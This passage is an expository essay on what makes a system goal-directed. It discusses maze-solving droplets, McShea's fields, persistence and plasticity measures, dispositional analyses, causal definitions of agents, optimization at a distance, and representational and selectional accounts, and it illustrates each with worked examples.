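The first two moves increase the straight-line distance to the exit, but Lee's number falls at every move, so the detour is also a descent. By the converse theorems, the same holds for any system that follows an unchanging law and settles stably at its end, however winding its route.

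A marble rolling down a winding gutter moves away from the lowest point at some bends, and a river sometimes turns away from the sea. These detours don't show that either has a goal, because the shape of the ground has already determined the route. A detour can be evidence of a goal only if the system itself plays some part in finding the way.

### Droplets in a maze

In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (2010), Lagzi, Soh and colleagues report that droplets found the shortest path through a maze to a source of acid. *Physical maze solvers* describes the set-up. The maze was about 16 millimetres on each side, with channels 1.4 millimetres wide, and held an alkaline solution of potassium hydroxide. The researchers put a block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit and waited about 40 seconds for the acid to spread. They then placed a droplet of fatty acid mixed with either mineral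 oil or the solvent dichloromethane at the entrance.

The fatty acid leaks out of the droplet, and the alkali removes protons from the acid molecules. More of the molecules keep their protons nearer the exit, which changes the surface tension of the liquid. The difference in surface tension across the droplet creates a flow that carries it towards the exit. According to Neatorama's *Humans and rats can traverse a maze* (2010), a blog post that repeats a news report, the trip took about a minute, and one droplet went the wrong way twice before getting back on course.

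The droplet takes detours, recovers from wrong turns and reaches the exit. But acid had spread through the corridors before the droplet arrived, and its concentration was highest near the exit. This gradient served the same purpose as Lee's numbers, and the droplet only had to follow it. *Physical maze solvers* speculates that all physical maze solvers first build up a gradient from the destination and then trace a path along it. In simulations, *Maze-solving by chemotaxis* (Reynolds, 2010) found that a body following a chemical gradient takes the shortest route whatever the layout of the maze, as one would expect if the spreading chemical finds the route.

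A control experiment supports this explanation. *Chemotaxis and auto-chemotaxis of self-propelling artificial droplet swimmers* (2016) used a different kind of droplet, which moves towards higher concentrations of a soap-like substance. When this substance was placed at the exit, its concentration rose along the best path and fell along detours and into dead ends. Without it, the droplets wandered through the entire maze, and those that got across travelled 15.5 millimetres on average, more than twice the shortest distance.

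One could test the droplets of Lagzi and colleagues further by replacing a wall with a fine mesh that lets the acid through but holds the droplet back. The steepest gradient might then lead straight through the mesh, and the droplet would press against it, as the filings press against the card because the magnetic field passes through it. Romeo can get round a wall even if he hears Juliet's voice through it, but the original droplet gets round walls only because they also block the acid.

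Some physical systems can find a route even though nothing in them resembles a traveller. *Physical maze solvers* describes an experiment in which researchers etched a maze into glass, filled it with helium and applied up to 30,000 volts between the entrance and the exit. The glowing gas marked the shortest path within half a second. If finding the best of several routes were enough for having a goal, the helium would have a goal.

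### Droplets that make their own signal

A newer experiment, reported by Aritra Mukhopadhyay and colleagues in *Automated decision-making by chemical echolocation in active droplets* (2026), uses no signal from the exit. They call the mechanism "chemical echolocation". TU Darmstadt's *Autonomous navigation through the labyrinth* (2026) explains that each droplet releases small amounts of chemicals as it moves. Walls and dead ends reflect these chemicals, which then push the droplet away from blocked corridors and towards open ones.

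In the simulations, droplets took the correct path at every junction, even in larger and more complex mazes. Simulated droplets that followed a chemical from the exit were less reliable farther away, where the signal was weaker. The researchers then put millimetre-sized polymer droplets in real mazes filled with water. The droplets slowed near junctions and turned away from dead ends, and most got out.

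The flexibility here belongs to the droplet much more than it did in the 2010 experiment, because the droplet produces the signal that guides it. But it is less clear that the exit is the droplet's goal. The exit attracts the droplet only because the way there is open. If the maze had two open exits, nothing in the mechanism would favour the one the researchers had in mind. "It avoids dead ends" describes the behaviour at least as well as "it seeks the exit".

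Living cells combine the two mechanisms. Tweedy and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing around corners*, found that cells solve mazes by creating their own chemical gradients. *Physical maze solvers* describes one such experiment, in which a skin-type cell entered a maze with an even concentration of a growth factor. As the cell consumed the growth factor around it, a gradient formed that led to the exit, because dead ends held a limited supply while the exit opened onto a plentiful one. The cell creates this gradient, but the outside supply determines its direction. Tweedy and colleagues also report that some combinations of cell speed, path complexity and the rate at which the attractant spreads send cells the wrong way.

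### Does the field supply the direction?

The biologist Daniel McShea, in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023), argues that nearly all goal-directed things are guided from outside by a larger physical structure in which they move or change. He calls this structure a field. It must extend well beyond the thing it guides and last long enough to keep guiding it. A bacterium follows a gradient of food, and a homing torpedo follows the sound that spreads out from a ship. The torpedo can start almost anywhere and recover from being knocked off course because the sound reaches it wherever it ends up.

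McShea's main example is a sea turtle that returns to breed on the beach where it hatched. Evidence suggests that young turtles imprint on the earth's magnetic field near that beach and later use the field to find their way back. McShea accepts that the turtle's brain is essential, but he says the field guides the turtle, because the turtle can learn where it is and which way the beach lies only from the field.

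On this view, the 2010 droplets can still have a goal even though they rely on the acid, since the turtle relies on the magnetic field. McShea accepts that even a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some degree. He rejects Nagel's way of excluding the ball, because an engine governor obeys natural laws just as the ball does. But he does exclude one billiard ball striking another, because the first ball acts only locally.

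He claims, as an empirical matter rather than by definition, that the goal-directed systems we know have this structure and that the alternatives would be impractical. For example, a self-driving car could in principle follow a stored list of every turn of the wheel, but even a small error would ruin the journey.

McShea is right that a turtle without a magnetic field would be lost, but he goes too far when he calls the field the only possible source of information about the goal. Two turtles from different beaches can swim through the same water, in the same magnetic field, and head for different places because they carry different imprints. McShea notes that a restaurant's neon sign draws hungry drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign, while a coyote avoids both. Where a traveller goes therefore depends on something about the traveller as well as on the field.

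The same is true of the droplet, whose chemistry makes it move towards acid, and of the ball, whose weight makes it move down. So the turtle can't differ from them merely by contributing something to its own motion. We could also draw the boundary elsewhere and count the droplet, the acid and the maze as one system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* shows how much this choice matters using Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that lets gas molecules pass through a door in one direction only. The gas ends up in one chamber wherever its molecules start, so the gas on its own seems to aim at shrinking. If we count the demon and its memory as part of the system, the memory still records where the molecules started, so the many starting states no longer lead to a single final state.

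### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea avoid the search for a definition and instead measure two features of systems that people already agree are goal-directed. They measure persistence by

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the chance that a random move would do so. A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always moves closer scores 1. For plasticity, they plot the length of each route against the starting distance from the goal, fit a straight line, and take

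Q = 1 ÷ slope.

A system that always heads straight for the goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. A system whose route grows by two centimetres for each extra centimetre of starting distance scores 0.5.

The researchers first applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria alternate between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and they swim straight for longer when the concentration is rising. The researchers recorded each bacterium's position every half second. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel, so only about 52% of the moves were towards the chemical. Plasticity was 0.714 for one arbitrary finishing line and 0.502 for another at a higher concentration.

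In the second test, a person moved one finger along the lines of a grid on a metal plate to find a hidden source of heat. Over 40 runs, the person first felt the warmth at an average distance of about four grid units (roughly 10 centimetres). Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to 12 units and was significantly higher where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176.

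These figures do not mean that bacteria are more plastic than people. Lee and McShea warn against the comparison because the two tasks were so different. The scoring also disadvantages the person, because it measures the starting distance in a straight line but the route in steps along the grid. A source one unit up and one unit across is 1.41 units away but takes two steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher could score below 1.

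The measures also do not capture what James admired in Romeo. Both tests count a move as good if it shortens the distance to the goal, so if we measure Romeo's distance from Juliet in a straight line, every step he takes away from her to get round the wall lowers his persistence. But a marble in a round bowl of honey scores 1, the maximum, on both measures, because the honey damps its motion so heavily that it rolls straight to the bottom from any side. This would not trouble Lee and McShea, who say the scores cannot show whether a system is goal-directed. McShea suggests that a complete measure might also consider how complex the field is and how precisely the system follows it.

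### The cat at the empty mousehole

Lee and McShea calculated the bacteria's plasticity using only those that reached the finishing line. The others had no complete route to measure. Definitions of goal-directedness in terms of flexible behaviour face the same difficulty, which Tugby calls the problem of failure. If a system has a goal because it reaches an outcome by various routes, it is unclear whether a system that never reaches the outcome can have that goal. A machine can have a target and overshoot it forever, as gradient descent does when its steps are too large.

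Braithwaite could drop the requirement that the system succeed, but then its behaviour may fit many goals. In Israel Scheffler's 1963 example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but it would crouch in the same way if it were after a bird. We could say the cat intends to catch a mouse, but Braithwaite and Nagel wanted to explain goals without other purposive notions such as intention.

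Many philosophers would instead look at what the cat would have done. On this proposal, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if and only if it would have caught a mouse had one appeared, chasing it if necessary. Tugby shows that this proposal faces the same counterexamples as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in other circumstances.

The first kind of counterexample is a "fink", which removes a disposition just when something would trigger it. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. Similarly, suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, yet it is after a mouse now. Lowell Nissen gave similar cases against Nagel in 1981, including a person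 who wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

David Lewis's remedy for finks was to consider only cases in which the thing keeps the internal properties that underlie its disposition. For the cat, this means asking what it would do if a mouse appeared and the cat's psychology stayed the same for long enough. But outside interference can still prevent success. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods stop the reaction by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium. A bird of prey might aim to kill but always miss because its prey casts confusing shadows.

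"Mimickers" cause the opposite error, because they produce the right behaviour without the disposition. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that makes a noise when struck, which so annoys a bystander that he tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Scheffler had noticed that his cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the proposed test makes cream a goal of the cat's crouching as well.

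An obvious response is to add that the system would reach its goal if there were no obstacles. Andrew Woodfield considered a proviso of this kind in 1976. Tugby objects that nobody could list every possible obstacle, and that if an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the outcome, the proviso makes the claim true of everything. On that definition, a rock on a hillside would rise to the summit if there were no obstacles, since gravity counts as one. This is the triviality objection again, and it now applies to any outcome, not only those the system approaches.

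Tugby does not claim that every such analysis must fail. He considers one by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman among the more promising, though he notes that it too faces a triviality worry. They say a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. This handles the salmon example, because most mice do not appear along with a better meal, but not the cream example, because the cat would also go after cream in most cases where cream appeared.

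Even a successful counterfactual analysis would not exclude the marble. A marble glued to the side of a bowl would roll to the bottom if someone dissolved the glue, whichever side it was on. Counterfactuals can explain how a system has a goal it never reaches, but they cannot exclude systems that meet the original conditions without having a goal.

A different approach counts giving up as part of having a goal. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require a goal-directed action to compensate for disturbances or use alternative strategies. It must also end or continue in a way that makes sense given the goal, as when the agent recognizes success or coherently abandons the goal. On this view, the cat that leaves the mousehole for salmon could still have been after a mouse. When a marble stops at the bottom of a bowl, nothing in it registers that it has arrived.

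### Goal-directedness as a power

Some philosophers hold that dispositions are real properties, or "powers", that we cannot reduce to facts about what would happen. A glass that never breaks still has the power to break, and this explains why it would break if someone dropped it. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness is a power that a complex system can exercise from various starting points and despite various obstacles. On this view, the power explains what the system would do, and facts about what it would do are evidence of the power but do not constitute it.

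Philosophers disagree about how a power can be directed at something that never happens. Some compare this to thinking about something that does not exist, and others describe it as a relation between properties. Nick Kroll defends a third view, that having a disposition just is being in a state directed at an end. Tugby does not choose between these views in the paper. On any of them, a system can fail to reach its goal and still have it, although he admits it is unclear how a system could have a power to do something impossible.

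This explains failure better than it explains which goal a system has. The cat has the power to catch mice and the power to lap up cream, even while it sleeps, so we can't tell from its powers alone which of them its crouching serves. Tugby could reply that the crouching comes from one power in particular, but an observer who sees only a crouching cat still needs a way to tell which.

The proposal is also open to Hobbes's complaint that an endeavour to be below does not explain why stones fall. Tugby can answer that his powers are not meant to replace the mechanisms that scientists describe, and that a goal-directed power needs plasticity and persistence, not just a single response. But the ball in the bowl has some of both. Tugby leaves open how much a power needs, and observes that if the threshold is low, most or even all powers might be goal-directed. In his book *Teleology*, he allows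 that even the rock cycle might well be a goal-directed system.

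## Must the goal be changeable, or the system responsive to consequences?

Turning a dial gives a thermostat a new target temperature, but no similarly small change will make a marble settle anywhere except the bottom of its bowl. Several writers have proposed conditions for goal-directedness based on what a system would do if its target, or the effects of its actions, were different. These conditions exclude some rocks that earlier ones included, but each either counts some version of the marble as goal-directed or classifies a system differently depending on how we describe it.

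### Redirecting a robot and a ball

*The ground of optimization* calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can redirect it. For example, altering a few memory cells can redirect a robot that is moving a vase. If a robot carries a ball to the lowest point of a valley, flipping a sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Without the robot, redirecting the ball requires reshaping the valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genetic code in all its cells at once. Flint tentatively suggests that changes which move the target but preserve robustness may point to something like the concept of an agent.

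A ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys seems to be retargetable, since a breath of air decides which valley it ends up in. Let x be its position, and suppose that friction is so strong that the ball's speed is proportional to the push of the slope:

dx/dt = x − x³.

The ridge is at 0 and the valley floors are at −1 and 1. A nudge to 0.001 sends the ball to 1, and a nudge to −0.001 sends it to −1. But the nudge only selects which basin the ball is in. If someone later moves the ball from 0.5 to −0.5, it rolls to −1, whichever way the first nudge went. To make it end up on the right from every start, we would have to reshape the landscape substantially by adding a constant push of more than about 0.385, the strongest push the slope exerts anywhere between the two valley floors.

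Flint counts the robot's memory as part of the system's configuration, so altering the memory moves the system from one basin to another, just as a nudge can move the ball. The difference is that the robot stores its destination separately from the vase it moves. If someone carries the vase across the room, the memory cells still hold the same destination. The ball has no separate record of its destination. Its own position determines which valley it rolls into, so disturbing that position can change where it ends up.

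We could therefore require that the new target stay the same even if whatever the system moves is later disturbed. This excludes the ball on the ridge but admits a funnel with a swivelling spout, which has no more of a goal than the bowl does. A marble dropped anywhere in the funnel comes out where the spout points. Turning the spout slightly changes the destination for every starting point, and moving the marble does not change it back. If a motor sets the spout's angle from a number in a computer's memory, the change can be as small as the one that redirects the robot.

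Retargetability also seems unnecessary for having a goal. A robot could store its destination in 1,001 places and follow the majority. Redirecting it would mean changing at least 501 copies, so it would be much harder to retarget than an ordinary robot, but no less goal-directed.

### Sensors and actuators

A reader of this literature noticed that it is easier to redirect an agent through its sensors than through its actuators, the parts that act on the world. A heating system will hold a higher temperature if someone turns up the dial or tampers with the sensor so that it reads low, but fitting a more powerful heater would not change the final temperature. The reader wondered whether an agent's goal lies at the last point in the causal chain where a disturbance still changes the target.

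This works for a heater that switches fully on below the set temperature and off above it. With the dial at 20 degrees, a sensor that reads 3 degrees low makes the room settle at about 23, and a stronger heater only gets it there sooner. It doesn't work for some thermostats that vary the heater's output. If the output is four times the gap between the dial and the room temperature T, the room loses heat at a rate equal to T in the same units, and it is 0 degrees outside, then the room settles where 4 × (20 − T) = T, at 16 degrees. A heater twice as strong raises this to about 17.8.

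The marble has the same asymmetry as the ideal thermostat. Doubling gravity doesn't change where the marble comes to rest, but tilting the bowl does. Redirecting a system through its sensors also doesn't always change its goal. A hiker with a faulty compass may walk to the wrong valley while still wanting to reach the same hut.

### Adapting to different consequences

Retargetability is also a weak test of which part of a system is the agent, because changing almost any part will alter the outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism and instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

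They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Changing either probability can reverse the better choice:

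| Circumstances | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 70% | 30% |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.25 | 30% | 70% |

In the last case, the mouse does better by choosing left and slipping right. A mouse that learns about these changes will change its choice.

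Kenton and colleagues define this through an experiment with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. They add a "mechanism variable" for each of these three variables to specify how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is the chance of slipping, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the cheese's likely location, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds the others fixed, and gives the mouse repeated trials in which to learn. If the mouse's decision rule changes, the experimenter draws an arrow from the altered mechanism to the decision rule.

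Scientists usually assume that mechanisms do not affect one another in this way. The law relating altitude to air temperature, for instance, is the same in flat countries and mountainous ones. In a plain causal chain, such as a row of falling dominoes, the experimenter would find no arrows between mechanisms and so no agents.

Further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops responding to the location of the cheese as well. The second experiment is important for the triviality objection because it distinguishes a response that depends on its consequences from one that a natural process produces regardless of them.

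### Does a ball adapt to a reshaped hill?

Suppose the ball's policy is the rule "move down the slope beneath you". When someone reshapes the hill, the ball still follows the same rule, so it does not adapt. But if we describe its policy as a list of the directions it starts rolling in from each place, reshaping the hill changes the list, and the ball appears to adapt.

The experiment with consequences still excludes the ball. Suppose someone catches the ball after its first centimetre and always puts it in the same box, so that its direction no longer affects where it ends up. If the experimenter reverses the slope, the ball still starts rolling the other way, which shows that it was responding to the slope and not to where the slope would take it.

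This verdict is reversed under a coarser description of a marble in a bowl, which has just two variables, the marble's resting place and its height there. The mechanism for the height is the shape of the bowl, and bending the bowl changes the resting place. To stop the resting place from affecting the height, an experimenter has to make the surface flat, and raising or lowering a flat surface doesn't change where the marble rests. The marble thus passes the same tests as the mouse, so the method classifies its resting place as a decision and its height as what the decision optimizes.

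Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies the right agents under five assumptions, one of which is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in this way. They acknowledge that the method can produce false positives without such assumptions. But someone asking whether the marble makes a decision cannot assume in advance that it does not.

They also grant that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes, and that a coarser description may affect whether the method finds an agent at all. For example, a learning system with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts their rewards is two agents in a detailed graph but one in a coarser graph. They advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and change, but this does not rule out the two-variable description of the marble. In 2025, Abel and colleagues argued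 that agency in general depends on the frame used to describe a system.

The choice of description matters for training too. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues generally do not count the finished policy as an agent, because it no longer changes, but they do count the training process, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy. Here they treat the whole process as one choice, and the marble also passes under that kind of description. In a single step of gradient descent, the computed step depends on the slope of the loss even if a programmer discards the step and resets the parameters to fixed values. Under this finer description, gradient descent fails for the same reason as the ball.

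### Thermostats, plumbers and awareness

The definition excludes thermostats, which many writers regard as simple goal-directed systems. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues reply that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

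But the same reasoning applies to the rock in the pipe if a plumber chose it. Had the pipe been wider, the plumber would have picked a larger rock, so the rock and the plumber together adapt. This is a sensible description of the plumber, but it gives us no reason to think the rock has a goal.

A system's failure to adapt to a change also counts as evidence against its having a goal only if the system is aware of the change. This is reasonable for people, since someone who flips the wrong switch because an electrician secretly swapped the wires still has their goal. The requirement is less clear for a marble or a thermostat. If "making it aware" covers any intervention that gets a system to respond, then bending the bowl makes the marble aware of the new shape. If awareness requires the system to acquire information, the definition needs a further condition that the causal graph does not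 supply.

The definition does have an advantage over tests of actual success. *Unsuccessful agents* argues that a working program for maximizing utility is still an agent even if its environment gives it no input or output. Such a program achieves nothing, but we can distinguish it from a rock by asking whether it would adapt in an environment where it could observe and act.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) adds a way to find out what an adaptive system has learned about its surroundings. Its algorithm mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the best decision changes. Suppose the mouse knows how often the cheese is normally on the left, but the experimenter does not. In a fraction w of trials, the experimenter puts the cheese on the right. If the mouse always makes the better choice and switches from left to right when w reaches 4/9,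 the cheese must normally be on the left 90% of the time, because the probability that it is on the right is then 4/9 + 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.5. The algorithm uses such switching points to recover the parameters of a causal model from decisions alone. A ball's first movement, by contrast, gives no information about the valley beyond because it depends only on the slope beneath the ball.

### Optimization at a distance

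John Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (johnswentworth, 2022) excludes rocks another way, by considering only systems that optimize something far away from themselves. Without this restriction, anyone can draw a boundary around a rock, call everything that crosses it an action, and say that the rock "wants" to do whatever it does. The essay represents the world as a causal graph, in which two things are far apart if many layers of causes and effects lie between them. Someone planning a party, for example, acts now to bring about an event many layers away.

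This condition handles the trivial goal well. A rock in the corner of a room barely changes the rest of the room, whereas a person might tidy it. The condition also explains why we ignore a person's hair colliding with air molecules when we list their actions. According to a theorem Wentworth relies on, distant parts of the graph affect each other only through a summary, which is typically small and omits the details of these collisions.

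One worry is that we can restate any distant goal as a nearby one. If A is an action, X a distant outcome and u(X) its value, we can assign the action the value

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the average value of the outcome if the system does A. For the original mouse, with cheese worth 1, choosing right has the value 0.7 and choosing left 0.3, and these values no longer mention the cheese. Wentworth replies that the translation does not generally work in reverse. Every distant goal yields a goal about actions, but a goal about actions, such as twitching in a certain way, need not correspond to any distant goal. He concedes that he has not yet demonstrated that some systems optimize at a distance while others do not.

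One of the harder cases commenters raised was a bacterium that follows a chemical gradient, since the chemicals it feeds on are right next to it. Wentworth answered that most agent-like things that last are optimizing their own future state, which is far away in time from their present decisions. But a rock at the top of a slope is also far, in this sense, from its own future position in the hollow, so this answer admits the rock as well as the bacterium. He added that robustness to changes in the environment is a further necessary condition, and that a rock looks unlike an optimizer because it lacks this robustness. This is true of a rock lying in a room, but a rock above a hollow still reaches the bottom after a moderate push, so the added condition does not exclude it.

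The commenter who raised the bacterium also imagined a person who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, which gives the rock a distant influence. Crediting the rock with the optimizing seems wrong, but the condition does not determine where to draw the boundary. Wentworth accepted this and said he was offering only necessary conditions.

The condition may not even be necessary. Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself, though he expected that such an agent would nearly always need to influence distant things to get what it cares about. Wentworth answered that he probably wouldn't care about an agent that didn't need to, because it would stay in its corner of the universe. That gives someone studying influential systems a good reason to ignore the agent, but it does not show that the agent lacks a goal.

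### Learning which world one is in

In her review of *The ground of optimization*, Kosoy defines agency as optimization plus learning. An agent, in her sense, can steer any universe in a whole class towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. She says this idea underlies the theory of reinforcement learning. It also appears in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that chooses each action based on all its earlier actions, observations and rewards. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that one could imagine such an agent with full knowledge of its environment, but researchers use AIXI to model optimization under uncertainty.

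*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) gives a mathematical version of this kind of learning. The controller keeps a weighted mixture of possible systems and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as results come in. Suppose it faces one of two machines and gives each a weight of 0.5. Pressing the left button produces food 80% of the time on machine 1 and 20% of the time on machine 2. If the controller presses left and food arrives, the weight of machine 1 rises to 0.8.

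The controller must not treat its own press as evidence about the machine. Suppose a controller built for machine 1 would press left 90% of the time, and one built for machine 2 would press left 10% of the time. An outsider who sees a left press might infer that machine 1 is probably present. But the controller chose left without knowing which machine it faced, so it can learn about the machine only from the arrival of food. The rule therefore treats past actions as interventions. After the food arrives, the controller gives machine 1 a probability of 0.8, so it presses left again with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

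This excludes global warming, as Kosoy intends, since a warming climate does not gather information about its planet and adjust its methods accordingly. A rock is harder to exclude if we focus on the phrase about steering many universes, because it would roll to a low place on many different hills, although nothing in it specifies which hill it is on. Gradient descent is similar, because the same update rule finds the minimum of both (θ − 3)² and (θ + 5)².

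The rock fails only if learning requires something more, such as keeping a record of earlier events and acting differently because of it. On a hard slope, the rock's next movement depends only on its present position and motion. But a river's channel is a kind of record. Flowing water wears it into the ground, and later floods run down it more easily than they would have run over the original surface. Excluding the river would require a reason why the channel does not count as something the river has learned, perhaps that it does not represent any fact about the landscape.

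Learning also seems unnecessary for having a goal. A chess program with a complete table of winning moves for an endgame has nothing left to learn there, but its moves are no less directed at checkmate than those of a player still working them out. Kosoy could accept this, because she is defining agency rather than goal-directedness.

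## Must the goal be represented, selected for or good for something?

Each of these conditions excludes the rolling rock, as does a fourth, that a system with a goal must work to keep itself in existence. But each of the four also excludes something that seems to have a goal, such as a homing missile or an exact copy of a living person. The conditions concern what is inside a system, how it came about or whom it benefits, so under any of them, two systems can behave in exactly the same way even though only one has a goal.

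### A state that stands for the goal

In 1979 the philosopher Fred Adams proposed that a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal. As Tugby explains, a feedback system takes its signals from this representation, not from the target itself. The position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, so the thermostat has that goal even if the heater is too weak to warm the room. The proposal would also identify the goal of Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, provided the cat has a mouse in mind.

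A rock rolling down a slope does not meet the condition that the goal be represented. The slope beneath it determines which way it moves next, but nothing in the rock or the hill seems to represent the hollow where it will stop.

But simple goal-directed systems don't seem to represent anything either. Tugby points out that the thermostat itself must have the representation, so it is not enough that people can read the dial. Woodfield thought that such talk about simple machines only draws an analogy with minds. The dial also has to stand for a temperature that the room may never reach. Thoughts can be about things that don't exist, a capacity philosophers call intentionality, and many philosophers, following Franz Brentano, hold that only minds have it. Explaining intentionality may also require mentioning goals, which would make the account circular.

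One reply is that physical things without minds can have intentionality. George Molnar argued that physical powers have it, because a power is directed at an effect that may never occur. Tugby thinks this view has serious problems. The view is also a poor way to exclude the rock, because mass is one of the properties that philosophers of powers have in mind, and if having mass is enough to represent the ground, the rock represents its goal.

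### The unused objective

It can be hard to say whether a program represents its goal, even when the program is fully known. On each pass through its loop, the square-root program in *The ground of optimization* takes its current estimate, x, and stores (x² − 2)² in a variable called "objective" and the slope, 4x(x² − 2), in one called "gradient". The gradient alone determines the next estimate and when to stop. The program never uses the objective, although it looks like a representation of the goal because it is zero only when x is a square root of 2. A programmer could delete the line that computes it and every estimate would stay the same. Adams's account requires a representation that guides the system, so the objective doesn't qualify.

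The gradient does guide the program, but it carries little information about the destination. At x = 1 the gradient is −4, so the program raises the estimate by 0.004. The gradient is also −4 at about 0.618, from which the estimate goes to √2, and at about −1.618, from which it goes to −√2. A gradient of zero doesn't always indicate success either, because it also occurs at x = 0, where the objective is at a peak. The gradient specifies only which way to move from the present estimate and how far. The slope beneath a rock affects the rock's movement in much the same way, so if the gradient represents a goal, the slope also represents the hollow where the rock comes to rest.

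A better candidate is the number 2 in the formula for the gradient. The program subtracts it from the square of the estimate, much as a thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting on its dial. The number stays the same while the estimate changes, and if a programmer replaces it with 3, the program finds √3. By this standard, the program meets Adams's condition about as well as a thermostat does.

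But the programmer could also multiply out the update rule:

new x = 1.008x − 0.004x³

This produces the same estimates, apart from rounding, without comparing anything with 2. (The program can stop when the estimate changes by less than 10⁻¹¹, which is equivalent to the original test.) Someone who thinks goals require representations can say that the first version has a goal and the second does not, because their account was never meant to depend on behaviour, but then a little algebra would be enough to remove a goal. They can instead say that the two new constants together represent 2, because 0.008 ÷ 0.004 = 2, but the shape of a bowl represents its lowest point in the same sense.

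### A history of selection or learning

Fred Dretske proposed a stricter notion of representation, which depends on a state's history. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings food, so the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, because its correlation with them is part of the reason why it came to cause pecking. The slope beneath a rock may correlate with the direction of the hollow, but that correlation is not part of the reason why the rock rolls down the slope.

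Larry Wright's account relies on the causes of behaviour and doesn't mention representation. The philosopher Koons (1998) attributes the same condition to Wright and to Charles Taylor. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of a result G just in case

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A rock above a hollow meets the first part, since rolling tends to bring it to the hollow. It fails the second because the slope beneath it makes it roll, and it would start rolling in the same way if someone had filled in the hollow. The bird meets both parts. It pecks because pecking has brought food before, so the explanation doesn't require future food to cause a present peck.

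Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's similar account of functions. Suppose that gas leaking from a hose knocks out everyone who comes to mend the hose, so the leak continues. The leak tends to disable people and persists because it does, yet disabling them is not its function. Butlin therefore relies on two kinds of history, natural selection and learning from feedback. He follows Nicholas Shea, who argues that these processes produce functions because they build complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes.

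Butlin then distinguishes functions from goals. A heart has the function of pumping blood but no goals. To have goals, in his view, a system must have learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, did not learn in this way. During training, it labelled an image, and gradient descent then adjusted its parameters using the correct label. Its answer had no effect on which image came next. Butlin concludes that the trained network, as distinct from the process that trained it, has functions but no goals.

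He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the score. DQN estimates the value Q of each action in each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect afterwards. After an action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (old estimate)

Here γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose one opening move scores 1 point and ends the game, while a second scores nothing but leads to a position where pressing a button scores 10. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the error. In the first game, the system makes the second opening move and presses the button. The error for the button is 10, so its estimate rises to 5. In the next game, the error for the second opening move is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25, already more than the 1 point the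 other move can earn. The system comes to prefer a move that scores nothing itself, because it leads to the button.

Behaviour alone can't reveal this difference. Engineers who know how such a player acts in every situation can train a second network to copy it by showing it the correct action for each one. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, although it plays identically, because its own learning did not depend on the consequences of actions.

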